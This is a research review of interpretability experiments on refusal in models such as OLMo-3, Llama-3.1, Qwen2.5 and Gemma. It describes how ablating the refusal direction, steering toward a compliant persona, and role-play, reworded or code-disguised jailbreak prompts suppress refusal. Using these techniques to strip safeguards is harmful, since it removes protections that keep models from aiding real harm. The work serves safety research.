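Reblitz-Richardson patched between pairs of requests that are similar in form but differ in harm. In an illustrative pair, the user asks in one request for a plan to embezzle from an employer without getting caught, and in the other for a plan to handle the employer's funds honestly. The experiment measured activity along the refusal and judgment directions, so it tests the refusal signal itself and not the text the model then writes.

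On the first 23 pairs, copying the whole state lowered OLMo-3's refusal signal by 0.083. Copying only the part in the moral subspace lowered it by 0.028, and copying only the part along the harm direction lowered it by 0.026. Three random directions had almost no effect. The moral subspace therefore influences refusal, but the harm direction alone has nearly the same influence. Copying the moral subspace part with the harm direction removed still lowered the signal by 0.013. The 95 percent interval excludes zero, but the effect is smaller than the 0.024 that the experiment could reliably detect.

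The central test widens the patch in steps. Reblitz-Richardson ranked up to 16 directions by how much they vary between moral and neutral texts, then copied the first one, three, eight or all 16. The transfer coefficient compares each partial patch with the full one:

$$R(k) = \frac{\text{effect of copying the first } k \text{ directions}}{\text{effect of copying the whole state}}$$

A second batch of 19 pairs brought the total to 42.

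| Directions copied | Transfer to moral judgment | Transfer to refusal | 95% interval for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.01 to 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.14 to 0.48 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.11 to 0.40 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.13 to 0.41 |

Increasing the number of copied directions from three to 16 considerably increased the transfer to moral judgment but not the transfer to refusal. Copying the harm direction alone gave a transfer to refusal of 0.33, which is about the level where it stops rising as more directions are copied. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on perceived harm and makes little use of the other moral content, even though that content is present and affects judgment.

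The gap between the two columns is less certain than it looks. Reblitz-Richardson gives no interval for the gap at individual widths. The closest available figure is the difference between the moral subspace's share of the full effect on judgment and its share of the full effect on refusal. That difference is 0.21, with a 95 percent interval from −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero. Settling whether the two shares differ would take about 140 pairs. There is better evidence that the refusal column is flat, since both the original pairs and the new ones show this. At eight and 16 directions, the value for judgment lies well outside the interval for refusal, but at three directions it lies inside. The judgment figures also come from the same set of pairs regardless of which pairs are used for refusal, so some of the gap could reflect the choice of requests.

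The harm direction transfers only a third of the full effect on refusal, and the 16 moral directions transfer a quarter. Most of the difference in the refusal signal between an embezzler and an honest bookkeeper therefore comes from something other than this harm direction or moral content as the study measures it. The source might be a finer sense of harm that one direction can't capture, the topic, or particular words.

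No single component in OLMo-3 detects harm and produces the signal. The strongest attention head accounts for 11.7 percent of the heads' specific contribution, and it takes 67 heads to reach 80 percent. None of the ten strongest heads responds mainly to harm or to moral content. If the model has a harm gate, many parts of the network compute it together.

One result also fits poorly with a complete separation of refusal from judgment. When Reblitz-Richardson ablated the judgment direction at layer 16, OLMo-3 refused 74 of 100 harmful requests instead of 62, while ablating random directions changed none of its decisions. This could mean that judgment feeds into refusal or only that this direction lies close to the refusal mechanism, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

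### Llama-3.1, Qwen2.5 and GPT-OSS

The result for Llama-3.1 was different, though only at an earlier layer. At layer 16, patches raised its refusal signal in some pairs and lowered it in others, with no consistent pattern. The same patches shifted moral judgment consistently, so the method was working. Reblitz-Richardson explains that Llama refused the harmful requests 83 to 100 percent of the time, which left the signal little room to change. Patches that removed harmful content from a request did lower the signal at layers 8, 12 and 14. Reblitz-Richardson infers that Llama's decision to refuse forms before layer 16, and reran the test on both models at layer 12.

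| | Transfer to moral judgment | Transfer to refusal | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3, layer 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| OLMo-3, layer 12 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| Llama-3.1, layer 12 | 0.79 | 0.85 | −0.06 |

In Llama, the moral directions carry about the same share of the effect on refusal as of the effect on judgment. Copying the harm direction alone transfers 0.59, so moral content beyond that direction seems to reach the refusal signal. Reblitz-Richardson checked whether this content was just harm in a more complicated form. Four harm directions together captured 0.21 of the moral directions that drive Llama's refusal, no more than the 0.24 captured by four directions for positive and negative sentiment.

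The two rows for OLMo-3 warrant some caution. Its gap shrinks from 0.42 to 0.10 when the patch moves from layer 16 to layer 12, the only layer at which the two models are comparable. The contrast between the models therefore rests mainly on the transfer to refusal, which is 0.43 in one and 0.85 in the other. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that layer 12 was one of several defensible choices.

Qwen2.5 falls in between. On 19 pairs, the moral directions transferred 0.54 of the effect on refusal, compared with 0.38 for the harm direction alone. The transferred share was 0.12 higher for judgment than for refusal (interval −0.04 to 0.25). When Reblitz-Richardson resampled the pairs, fewer than 1 percent of the samples showed refusal levelling off at harm, as in OLMo-3, but only 44 percent showed Llama's broad pattern. The planned verdict for such a result was "indeterminate", which seems right.

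The evidence for GPT-OSS is only correlational, and nobody has yet run the patching test on it. Measured while the model reasons before answering, its refusal direction has a cosine of 0.49 with the harm direction and 0.13 with the moral content that remains once harm is removed. Measured at the user's instruction, the cosine with harm is 0.977, but the two directions there come from overlapping sets of prompts, so they could hardly differ. The model's refusals can also change as it reasons.

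OLMo-3 provides the best evidence here for the harm-gate account. If the Assistant judged each request using everything the network understands about morality, more of that understanding should reach the refusal signal. But the signal could look equally narrow if the Assistant objected to requests mainly because they would hurt someone. The result therefore counts against a readout account in which the Assistant is morally sophisticated, but much less against one in which the Assistant mostly cares about harm.

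The Llama-3.1 results are evidence against the harm-gate account, because a narrow harm detector should not respond to so much other moral content. The readout account can explain these results, but so can two others. On the expression-gate account, the network computes the signal from the request's content, which can include its moral character. On the training-origin account, training could have produced a broad moral evaluation that now runs without the Assistant. The GPT-OSS results are weak evidence for the harm-gate account, and the Qwen2.5 results are slight evidence against its narrowest form.

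These differences may not generalise, because the models differ in size, training data and training method, and all the patching results come from a single research programme.

### Alarming words and particular topics

Unlike the bookkeeper's request, the embezzler's contains "embezzle" and "without getting caught", so patching between them may copy the network's response to those words along with its recognition of harm. A gate that responded only to vocabulary would be cruder than any the harm-gate account proposes.

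Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, separated harm from alarming wording by crossing the two. The harmful requests came from one public collection, AdvBench, and Kwon divided them by whether they contained words from a fixed list. The harmless requests that sound dangerous came from XSTest, which includes questions such as how to kill a Python process, meaning how to stop a running program. Ordinary harmless requests came from Alpaca. There were 120 prompts of each kind, and a classifier trained on the model's internal activity scored how harmful the model represented each one to be. These are the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B:

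| Prompts | Refused | Average harm score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with alarming words | 100% | 0.983 |
| Harmful, without them | 100% | 0.982 |
| Harmless, with alarming wording | 59% | 0.225 |
| Harmless, plain | 8% | 0.035 |

Since this model refused every harmful request, the test couldn't show whether alarming words made it more likely to refuse them. Kwon repeated the test on SmolLM2-1.7B, which refuses less often. It refused 66 percent of the harmful requests with alarming words, 59 percent of those without, and 12 percent of the harmless ones that sound dangerous. In both models, harm affects refusal far more than vocabulary does, although vocabulary has some effect. The first model's jump from 8 to 59 percent on harmless requests probably exaggerates that effect, because the two groups of requests come from different collections and also differ in style.

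Kwon also withdrew an earlier conclusion that refusal depends on something separate from harm. The conclusion was based on a cosine of about 0.1 between a direction for harm and a direction for refusal in the deeper layers. But the prompts included many harmless questions that the model refused because of their wording, and those mistaken refusals had lowered the cosine.

Wording can have larger effects on requests near the boundary. *Which Words a Model Fears* added a single unrelated, alarming word to 130 harmful requests that all eight models had answered. This raised refusal by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model. When the researchers added especially provocative words to harmless requests for Qwen3.5-4B, the model treated the added word as part of what the user wanted in 98.6 percent of the resulting refusals. The word had apparently changed the model's understanding of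 the request, so the refusal could still express a considered judgment about the request as the model understood it.

Lee, Breck and Arditi looked for influences on the refusal signal without deciding in advance what they would be. In *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, they studied Gemma 2 2B. They took the activity along the refusal direction at layer 15 as their measure, $R$, and calculated its gradient with respect to the activity $\mathbf{x}$ at layer 5. The gradient points in whichever direction would raise the refusal signal fastest. They then compared it with the directions $\mathbf{d}_i$ of features from a sparse autoencoder:

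$$\text{RG}_i = \mathbf{d}_i \cdot \nabla_{\mathbf{x}} R$$

Making a high-scoring feature more active should raise the refusal signal. Lee and colleagues scored features on three requests that the model normally answers. When the request was for a strategy for hugging someone, the top features included those for sexual content, sexual violence and domination. The top features were death and infectious disease for a request about an experiment on a new bacterium, and danger and scams for a question about getting a client to pay. Features for greetings and social gestures had negative scores on the hugging request, so strengthening them should make refusal less likely.

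The team then added single features to Gemma's activations at the prompt tokens. Gemma began to refuse, and the reasons it gave matched the added feature. With the scam feature added, it answered the payment question by refusing to explain how to scam people. When the team steered along the refusal direction instead, Gemma replied more vaguely, saying that asking for payment is legitimate and then warning against pressuring clients.

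Matching reasons are weak evidence on their own, because a feature added to the prompt will affect whatever the model writes, and models often give justifications that have little to do with why they refused. The better evidence is that the top features raised the refusal signal more than randomly chosen features did. In the comments, Lee and colleagues called the three prompts "very cherry-picked" and said that the method suits requests close to the border of refusal. The post came out of a two-week research sprint, and the choice of layer 5 was arbitrary.

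None of the features listed for these requests concerns who is answering. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, accordingly place these content features before the refusal signal and an effect of persona after it. But the gradient method could easily miss character even if the readout account were true. In the toy model, that account has $r = h \times c$, so the gradients are

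$$\frac{\partial r}{\partial h} = c, \qquad \frac{\partial r}{\partial c} = h$$

A default Assistant has $c = 1$, and a request for hugging advice might have $h = 0.1$. The refusal signal is then ten times as sensitive to perceived harm as to character, so making the Assistant more scrupulous barely changes the signal when the request is nearly harmless. Character should affect the gradient more for plainly harmful requests, but Lee and colleagues expect the refusal signal to be near its maximum for those, which leaves the method little to measure.

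### From moral understanding to the Assistant's character

The patching experiments have a similar limitation. Both requests in a pair go to the same default Assistant, so the two states differ only in what changes with the request. Because $c = 1$ in both runs, the readout account and the harm gate predict the same signal. The copied activity might well include the Assistant's objection to embezzlement, but the experiments could not show that the objection is the Assistant's.

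The moral subspace isn't a proxy for the Assistant's values either. It separates texts with moral content from texts without it, so it measures whether the network recognises that something is morally significant. A novelist needs that understanding to write cruel characters as well as kind ones. The subspace also forms before the Assistant does. Reblitz-Richardson tracked it through OLMo-3's training and found that by the end of pre-training it had nearly reached its final form for that phase, while the refusal direction had only a weak precursor. Post-training rotated the subspace by about 40 degrees, after which it didn't change further.

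The judgment direction comes somewhat closer to a verdict, since it separates approval from disapproval. But calling an action wrong is different from being unwilling to help with it. A persona that doesn't care about harm could still answer a moral question correctly.

Reblitz-Richardson included one direction related to persona, obtained by subtracting the average activity on neutral texts from the average on texts in an assistant's voice. Ablating it at layer 16 of OLMo-3 changed the decision on one of 100 harmful requests. This is only slight evidence against a role for character, because the direction tracks how an assistant sounds, and an Assistant that lost its manner of speaking might still object to harmful requests. Ablation is also a weak test in this model, since ablating the refusal direction itself at the same layer fails to suppress refusal overall. Reblitz-Richardson never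 patched the voice direction or any other persona state between runs.

Patching between two personas on the same request would capture the persona's effect on the model's state, which cancels out in the matched requests. *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) describes patches of this general kind, though not for refusal. The researchers gave a model different persona instructions in two runs and overwrote the stored attention records of one run with those of the other. The model uses these records to draw on earlier tokens when it processes later ones. After a few sentences the two personas have written different text, so the copied records carry the source persona's words as well as its character. To control for this, the researchers ran both personas over identical text, changing only the instructions.

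Measuring refusal at the decision token avoids much of this difficulty, because neither persona has written anything yet. But the wording of the instructions could still affect refusal. A prompt that describes a ruthless smuggler contains alarming words, which can make refusal more likely regardless of the persona. The comparison therefore needs instructions with similar vocabulary, and a check that the harm representation stays the same under both.

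The experimenter must also avoid copying the refusal signal along with the persona. If the patch copies the whole state at the decision token after the signal has formed, refusal will change under any account in which the two runs have different signals. The experimenter should instead patch an earlier layer or copy only persona directions perpendicular to the refusal direction. The results for Llama-3.1 suggest that layer 16 would already be too late in that model. They also suggest using requests that the model refuses about half the time, so that the signal can move either way.

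Widening the patch in steps could also show whether the Assistant's concern for others transfers as much to the refusal signal as its whole personality does.

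## Whether judgment survives when refusal is suppressed

If the refusal direction only carries a judgment about the request to the response, ablating it should leave that judgment intact. The model should still represent a request for poison as dangerous, and the Assistant should still object to it. The rest of the character should survive too, including traits unrelated to refusal.

In the toy model, ablation sets $r$ to 0 and leaves $h$ and $c$ unchanged under every rule, so finding that a model still recognises harm after ablation wouldn't favour the readout account over the harm gate. It would be more informative if ablation made a model worse at moral questions or changed its temperament, because that would mean either that the direction carries something that judgment depends on or that ablation disturbs more than its target.

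"Judgment" also covers three things that could survive separately: knowing that a request is harmful, disapproving of it, and acting on that disapproval without refusing. For example, a clerk asked to stamp a forged document might know that forgery hurts people but not mind, disapprove but stamp it anyway, or disapprove and deliberately lose the document. The three need different measurements, and researchers have measured knowledge of harm far more thoroughly than the other two.

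### Knowing that a request is harmful

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for the model's knowledge of whether a request is harmful at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the template's markers. They sorted plain requests by whether they were harmful and whether the model refused them. Harmful requests that the model refused formed one cluster of activity, and harmless requests that it answered formed another. The informative cases were the model's mistakes, in which it answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one.

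At the last token of the instruction, the model's activations for harmful requests it went on to answer were closer to the harmful cluster. By the last token of the prompt, they were closer to the activations for harmless requests it answered. Activations for harmless requests that the model wrongly refused moved the opposite way. Activations at the end of the instruction therefore reflected whether the request was harmful, while those at the end of the prompt reflected whether the model would refuse it.

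The model's assessment of harm might have changed between the two tokens. To rule this out, Zhao and colleagues took a harm direction from the first token and a refusal direction from the second, and steered along each. Both made models refuse harmless requests, so counting refusals could not distinguish them. The team therefore added a question to each request, asking the model to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. For a request about baking a cake, the unsteered model answered "No". Steering along the harm direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The team concluded that the harm direction changes how the model interprets the request, while the refusal direction mostly produces words of refusal.

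The conclusion about the refusal direction is the weaker one, because "No" is both the correct answer about the cake and a word of refusal. The conference slides by Zhao and colleagues include the same test with a bomb. The unsteered model answers "Certainly", and steering along the refusal direction changes this to "No". The vector probably promotes the word "No" whatever the question, rather than making the model judge bombs harmless. If so, the answer about the cake is weak evidence about the model's judgment.

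In the comments on the LessWrong version of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the team confirmed that the "refusal rate" in this test is the rate at which models answer "No". They added that without the forced choice, steered models sometimes decline and sometimes say something like no. Wording the question so that "No" means "harmful" half of the time would distinguish a tendency to say "No" from a judgment about harm.

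Reblitz-Richardson repeated the test of the harm direction with mixed results. Steering along it flipped 33 percent of answers in Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama-3.1-8B, it flipped 23 percent at first but none in a rerun that included a random direction as a control.

Steering adds a refusal signal, but the prediction is about what happens without one, so the closest evidence from Zhao and colleagues comes from models that failed to refuse. Some prompts designed to bypass refusal lowered the refusal signal but left the harm signal high. Retraining a model to accept harmful instructions also left its harm signal largely unchanged. A classifier built on the harm signal detected 75 percent of the persuasively worded harmful prompts that had succeeded against Qwen2, while Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model, detected 17.8 percent.

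The harm signal doesn't always survive, though. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of prompt that had succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B. Role-play prompts left the harm signal high and the refusal signal low. Reworded requests lowered the harm signal, and requests disguised as code lowered both. In the last two cases, the model had apparently not detected the harm before it started to answer. The harm signal came back over the first 32 tokens of the answer, but only moderately for the disguised requests. By then, however, the network was processing a harmful answer, and it might register the harm in the same way if someone else had written that answer.

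The role-play result matches the readout rule, which gives $r = 0$ when $h = 1$ and $c = 0$. But Chua and colleagues analysed only successful prompts, which favours cases with a weak refusal signal. The prompts' wording could also have lowered the signal without changing the character.

In a more direct exception, *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that steering a model towards compliance also moved its representations of harmful prompts towards those of harmless ones at layer 30. This steering can therefore change what the model represents about a request as well as what it does. But compliance steering is a different intervention from ablating the refusal direction, and a difference between harmful and harmless prompts so late in the network might partly reflect the decision to refuse.

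### Recognised in the middle layers, refused in the late ones

Refusal also fails without any intervention or trick when a user writes in a language in which the model has had less safety training. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) studied this in Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and the major Indian languages. They translated matched harmful and harmless prompts into English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam.

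The middle of the network was least tied to any one language. A classifier could identify the prompt's language from the network's activity with 99.6 percent accuracy at layer 1, only 40 percent at layer 11, and 96 percent at layer 18. At layer 11, the harm direction for English had a cosine of about 0.90 with those for the Indian languages, which had cosines of about 0.95 with one another, so recognition of harm is largely shared across languages.

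The change in activity that accompanies a refusal grows from a length of 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18, the last layer. Its cosine with the harm direction never exceeds 0.10 in the pooled data and ranges from 0.04 to 0.15 for individual languages at layer 11.

Refusal can still depend on harm despite these nearly right angles. When Kompella and Mahajan added the harm direction at layer 10 while the model wrote each token, the model refused 65 percent of the harmful requests it had previously answered, compared with 4 percent of harmless ones. A random direction of the same length produced a refusal rate of about 13 percent. Adding the harm direction in a single pass made refusal words more probable at layer 10, but the effect was gone by the output. In this model, recognising harm seems to cause refusal over many tokens of reasoning.

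Weaker recognition of harm in other languages could account for part of the gap between languages, so Kompella and Mahajan's conclusion that the gap is not a failure to detect harm is somewhat too strong. The English harm direction is longer than the others (37.4 against 22 to 25), and classifiers detect harm about 7 percentage points more accurately in English. Their refusal direction also failed to steer the model reliably, so it correlates with refusal but has not been shown to control it. The evidence about timing comes from one reasoning model, and a language model judged most of the outputs.

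*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports the converse test, in which ablating a harm direction in Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B reduced refusal from about 94 percent to about 60 percent. Recognition of harm contributes to refusal in these models, but most refusals remained after the ablation. Other directions may carry the same knowledge, or something besides recognition of harm may also contribute to refusal.

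The angle between the harm and refusal directions also depends on the layer. Chua and colleagues found the two closely aligned around layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B and nearly perpendicular only in late layers. Ablating the refusal direction in that model's middle layers may therefore also remove some of the harm signal.

### Moral judgment before and after ablation

Reblitz-Richardson measured refusal and moral judgment in the same models before and after ablation. The judgment test consisted of 48 scenarios with a fixed choice of answers. On a set of borderline and harmful requests, ablation reduced OLMo-3's refusal rate from 0.25 to 0.00, while its moral judgment hardly changed (0.73 against 0.75). A second set of harmful requests allowed a comparison of three models:

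| Model | Refusal before | Refusal after | Moral judgment before | Moral judgment after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.575 | 0.000 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.875 | 0.812 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.900 | 0.475 | 0.75 | 0.604 |

Across the 48 scenarios, OLMo-3 gained two correct answers, Qwen2.5 lost three and Llama-3.1 lost seven. The changes in OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5 are within the range produced by random ablations. The prediction holds for these two models, although a loss of a few percentage points could easily go undetected with only 48 scenarios.

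Llama-3.1's judgment got worse when the refusal direction was ablated. Its score fell to 0.604, while random ablations of the same size left it at 0.747, with a spread of only 0.007, and ablating the direction for an assistant's voice left it at 0.75. The drop is therefore specific to the refusal direction. With that direction ablated at half strength, Llama gave four fewer correct answers but its refusal rate was still 0.90, so the loss of judgment can't be a result of the model no longer refusing. A refusal threshold like the toy model's would explain why judgment declined first, because halving a strong signal may not change any refusal decisions, but anything that depends on the signal's exact strength gets worse immediately.

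Reblitz-Richardson attributes the loss to the broad moral content that affected Llama's refusal signal in the patching experiments. If the direction carries some of that content, ablating it also removes something the model uses to answer moral questions. A simpler explanation may be that Llama lost part of its representation of harm, which many moral questions depend on. The ablation took place at layer 13, close to where Chua and colleagues found harm and refusal most closely aligned.

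Under either explanation, the direction does more in this model than produce refusals. The readout account can explain this if one evaluation passes through the direction and is then used for both refusals and moral answers. The harm gate account can explain it if the direction carries information about harm that both need. The drop doesn't favour either account, but it does show that ablation affects Llama's moral judgment as well as its refusals.

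After ablation, a classifier could still identify moral content in the activity of all three models with perfect accuracy. This is limited evidence that their judgment survived, because the classifier was also perfect before ablation and could miss substantial damage. Llama's answers that should have used the moral content got worse, even though that content remained detectable.

The same test is not possible on GPT-OSS-20B, where Reblitz-Richardson found no single direction whose ablation removed refusal and left the text coherent.

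Even the good scores for OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5 measure only general moral competence, not whether the Assistant disapproves of the request it is currently answering. Someone could ask an ablated model directly whether it disapproves, but a "no" would be hard to interpret. Voicing an objection may depend on the same signal as refusing, so the model might still disapprove but be unable to say so. An independent measure of disapproval in the model's activations, taken from conversations in which the Assistant objects without refusing, would avoid this problem.

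### Side effects on optimism and doubt

If the direction only expressed refusals, ablating it should also leave decisions unchanged when there is nothing to refuse. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, tested this with share prices. Two models, from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3 families, played the research director of an investment fund. They read identical briefings on 60 companies listed in Warsaw and predicted whether each share would rise or fall in the coming week. Fafuła compared each original model with a version whose refusal direction someone else had removed. Over 18 weeks, with five samples per decision, the four models made 21,600 predictions. The original models never refused.

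The versions without the direction predicted a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points in Gemma (95 percent interval 8.5 to 16.0) and 7.4 in Qwen (5.0 to 9.7). Fafuła had registered this hypothesis in advance. A rising market can't explain the gap, because both versions were given the same evidence and the gap also appeared in weeks when the market fell. General damage to the models is also unlikely to explain it, because every answer had the required format, although Gemma became somewhat less specific about what would change its prediction.

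Each model also had to write a sentence criticising its own decision. Suppressing refusal reduced words of uncertainty in these sentences from 3.68 to 2.73 per hundred in Gemma and from 3.46 to 1.29 in Qwen. This result is exploratory because Fafuła settled the word list only after the run. Concessions such as "although" became more common, but stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.008 in Gemma and rose by 0.109 in Qwen.

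All the modified models came from one source, which has not fully published its procedure. Fafuła tested them on one task, only in Polish, while they played one role, so the changes may belong to that role and not to the models' default character. Fafuła also did not include a control with a random direction removed in the same way, and did not investigate the mechanism.

The absence of refusals doesn't mean that there was nothing for ablation to remove. Suppose a later part of the network computes some other quantity, such as how promising a share looks, as $\mathbf{w}^{\mathsf{T}}\mathbf{x}$. Ablating the refusal direction changes that quantity by

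$$\Delta = -\,(\mathbf{w}^{\mathsf{T}}\hat{\mathbf{r}})\,(\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\mathsf{T}}\mathbf{x})$$

The first factor measures how much the two directions overlap, and the second measures how far the activity extends along the refusal direction. The second factor tends to be lower for harmless prompts than for harmful ones, but it need not be zero. If the overlap is 0.1 and the second factor is −20, ablation raises the quantity by 2, even though the model would not have refused.

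It is unclear why the directions overlap. They may share a basis in the Assistant's character, since a cautious Assistant both refuses dangerous requests and worries about losses, and the refusal direction would carry some of that caution. Alternatively, the intervention may be imprecise. The averaging may have picked up a gloomy tone in the harmful prompts as well as refusal, and removing that tone would make any forecast more optimistic. Confidence rose in one model and fell in the other, which suggests that at least some of the overlap is specific to each model. Optimism shifted the same way in both, which fits a common cause better, but two models would agree on the sign half of the time by chance.

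*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes another side effect of ablating the refusal direction. The researchers added a vector for a concept such as "bread" to Gemma3-27B's activations and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Ablation raised the detection rate from 10.8 to 63.8 percent and the false alarm rate from 0 to 7.3 percent. The researchers suggest that refusal training also teaches models to deny having inner states. In support, they found that training models to affirm such states also raised detection. They kept the injected vectors weak because stronger ones made the ablated model incoherent, which suggests that ablation also impaired the model somewhat in general.

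The figures are consistent with a change in the model's readiness to say yes, and ablation may not have improved the model's access to its own activity. If the model's evidence for an injection follows a bell curve with the same spread whether or not there is an injection, the rates after ablation put the centers of the two curves 1.8 standard deviations apart. If they were equally far apart before ablation, a detection rate of 10.8 percent would go with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 percent, which is close to the observed rate of zero.

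A weaker tendency to answer "no" might explain several of these results. Steering along the refusal direction produced "No" in the test by Zhao and colleagues, while ablating it produced more reports of injected thoughts and more predictions that shares would rise. Fafuła also considers a general shift towards positivity or agreeableness. A weaker tendency to answer "no" could even account for Llama's lower moral score, if most of the seven lost answers approved of something wrong. Checking that would require a breakdown of the errors, not just the overall accuracy.

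Such a tendency might be a trait of the Assistant or a verbal habit left by training on refusals. To find out, researchers could ablate directions chosen to leave answers to harmless requests unchanged, like those that Wollschläger and colleagues searched for. If the optimism disappears with these directions, the original intervention was imprecise. If it persists, caution about shares and refusal of harmful requests probably have something in common in the network.

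### Acting on disapproval without refusing

A character that disapproved of a request but could not refuse might still give a deliberately useless answer, steer the user towards something harmless, or end the conversation. Ablation experiments show a few signs of this. In the 2024 experiment, some of the ablated Llama-3 8B's answers were safe without being refusals, though some of these may reflect ignorance rather than unwillingness. Llama-2 7B's default system prompt also greatly reduced harmful answers after ablation. A character could have acted through a mechanism other than this direction, or the prompt could have strengthened a second refusal mechanism that the ablation missed.

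Reblitz-Richardson found a more suggestive case in OLMo-3. Ablating the refusal direction from the activity of a single layer made the model newly refuse 33 of 100 harmful requests and stop refusing 17, but did not change its moral judgment. All 17 of the new answers opened with "Certainly, however" and then redirected the user. A score based on refusals counts these answers as compliance, though the model still did not help. Researchers see similar redirection without refusal when they steer models towards the Assistant persona. But this ablation left most refusals in place, so the redirections may come from a weakened refusal signal rather than a separate objection.

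The more thorough ablation left less room for resistance of this kind. Reblitz-Richardson gave the models borderline requests under four persona instructions. Ablation raised compliance from 0.75 to 1.00 in OLMo-3, from 0.90 to 1.00 in Qwen2.5 and from 0.70 to 0.95 in Llama-3.1. The differences between personas in OLMo-3 shrank towards zero, as they must when compliance reaches 1.00 under all of them. The toy model predicts this if character affects the response only through the refusal direction. That condition may not have held, because an evasive or deliberately poor answer might have counted as compliance.

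Leaving a conversation is easier to distinguish from refusing. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (2025) compared how often models leave when they have the option with how often they refuse. On continuations of real conversations, models left 0.29 to 32 percent of the time, depending on the model and how it could leave. The researchers warn that one of their methods probably overestimates this rate. On a purpose-built test set, the median rate was 1.7 percent for OpenAI's models, 2.2 percent for Anthropic's and 3.9 percent for open-weight models.

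The most informative test of an ablated model compares how often it leaves the conversation when a request is harmful and when a request is harmless but equally unpleasant or tedious. If it leaves more often over harmful requests, its recognition of harm still affects its behavior. If the difference also depends on the persona, with the default Assistant leaving and an indifferent character staying to help, that would be much better evidence that the Assistant's disapproval had survived.

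## Steering a model towards a compliant persona

The experiments so far changed the request or the refusal signal, but Zhong and Li changed the persona. They steered Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B towards a character they call compliant and gave both models harmful requests. Then they tried to restore refusal, either by adding the refusal direction or by ablating the persona direction. The toy model's accounts predict different results in these situations.

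### The experiment and its results

Zhong and Li built the persona direction by subtraction, much as others build the refusal direction. They wrote eight instructions for a character who answers every question fully and eight for one who withholds information, and paired each instruction with 15 questions. They used GPT-4o to filter out responses that didn't show the intended trait or didn't make sense, which left about 200 samples for each character. They measured the model's activity at the last token before the reply. They built the refusal direction from 450 harmful and 450 harmless prompts.

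They also built directions for eight other traits in opposing pairs, such as callous and supportive. Steering towards the unpleasant traits made the models more hostile, and steering towards the pleasant ones made them more attentive to the user's feelings, so the method does capture something about character. But they used only the compliant direction in the refusal experiments. A callous persona would have been closer to the toy model's $c = 0$, which represents a character who does not care about harm.

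The test used 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark. A response counted as a refusal if its first 500 characters contained a phrase such as "I cannot". A response with no such phrase counted as a bypass if at least one of two harm classifiers flagged it. Zhong and Li called all other responses degenerate.

They added the persona vector at layer 20 (Llama has 32 layers and Qwen has 28). They added the refusal direction either early (layer 14) or late (layer 22, or both 22 and 24).

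| Intervention | Llama: refusal | Llama: bypass | Llama: degenerate | Qwen: refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 1.0% | 1.6% | 69.0% |
| Persona added | 1.6% | 42.2% | 56.2% | 31.9% |
| Persona added, refusal added at layer 14 | 2.6% | 95.8% | 1.6% | 23.0% |
| Persona added, refusal added at layer 22 | 42.8% | 30.7% | 26.5% | 69.6% |
| Persona added, refusal added at layers 22 and 24 | 65.5% | 24.6% | 9.9% | 70.0% |
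| Persona added, then ablated at layer 20 | 96.8% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 67.1% |
| Persona added, then ablated at layer 22 | 85.9% | 10.2% | 3.8% | 75.7% |
| Persona added, then ablated at layer 24 | 49.8% | 18.8% | 31.3% | 38.3% |
| Persona added, random direction ablated at layer 22 | 1.6% | 44.4% | 54.0% | 32.3% |

Steering towards the compliant persona almost eliminated refusal in Llama and roughly halved it in Qwen. Adding the refusal direction early did not restore refusal in either model. Adding it late restored refusal partly in Llama and fully in Qwen, which had a much lower baseline refusal rate.

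In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li argue for the expression-gate account, in which the persona acts in the late layers on a refusal signal that is already complete. The title could suggest the opposite order, with the persona helping to set the signal. In their workshop abstract, they make the milder claim that personas "can condition refusal".

At face value, the results fit the expression gate well, since it predicts both of the main findings. The harm gate predicts that changing the persona won't affect refusal, but refusal fell by 96 percentage points in Llama. The readout account predicts that restoring the signal restores refusal, but adding it early didn't. The expression gate can also explain why adding the signal late helped, if it entered after the point where the persona blocks it.

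### An intervention that could only act late

Adding the persona vector at layer 20 cannot affect layers 1 to 19 while the model reads the prompt, so any refusal signal that has formed by layer 14 is the same with and without the vector. Reblitz-Richardson's patching results suggested that whether Llama-3.1 refuses is settled before layer 16, so the vector was added after the signal it was supposed to influence had formed. The experiment therefore could not have shown that the Assistant's character sets that signal, even if it does so every time the unsteered model refuses.

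It does test whether character can act after the signal has formed, which would leave the readout account incomplete without refuting it.

The answer may also depend on the layer, since activity along the refusal direction exists at both layer 14 and layer 22. If the persona vector leaves the signal unchanged at layer 14 but lowers it at layer 22, the early signal would behave as the expression gate predicts, while the late signal would depend on both harm and persona, as in the readout rule. Measuring the signal at each layer while steering could check this. Adding the vector in an earlier layer, before the signal forms, would be a better test of the readout account.

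### Why the best recovery is the least informative

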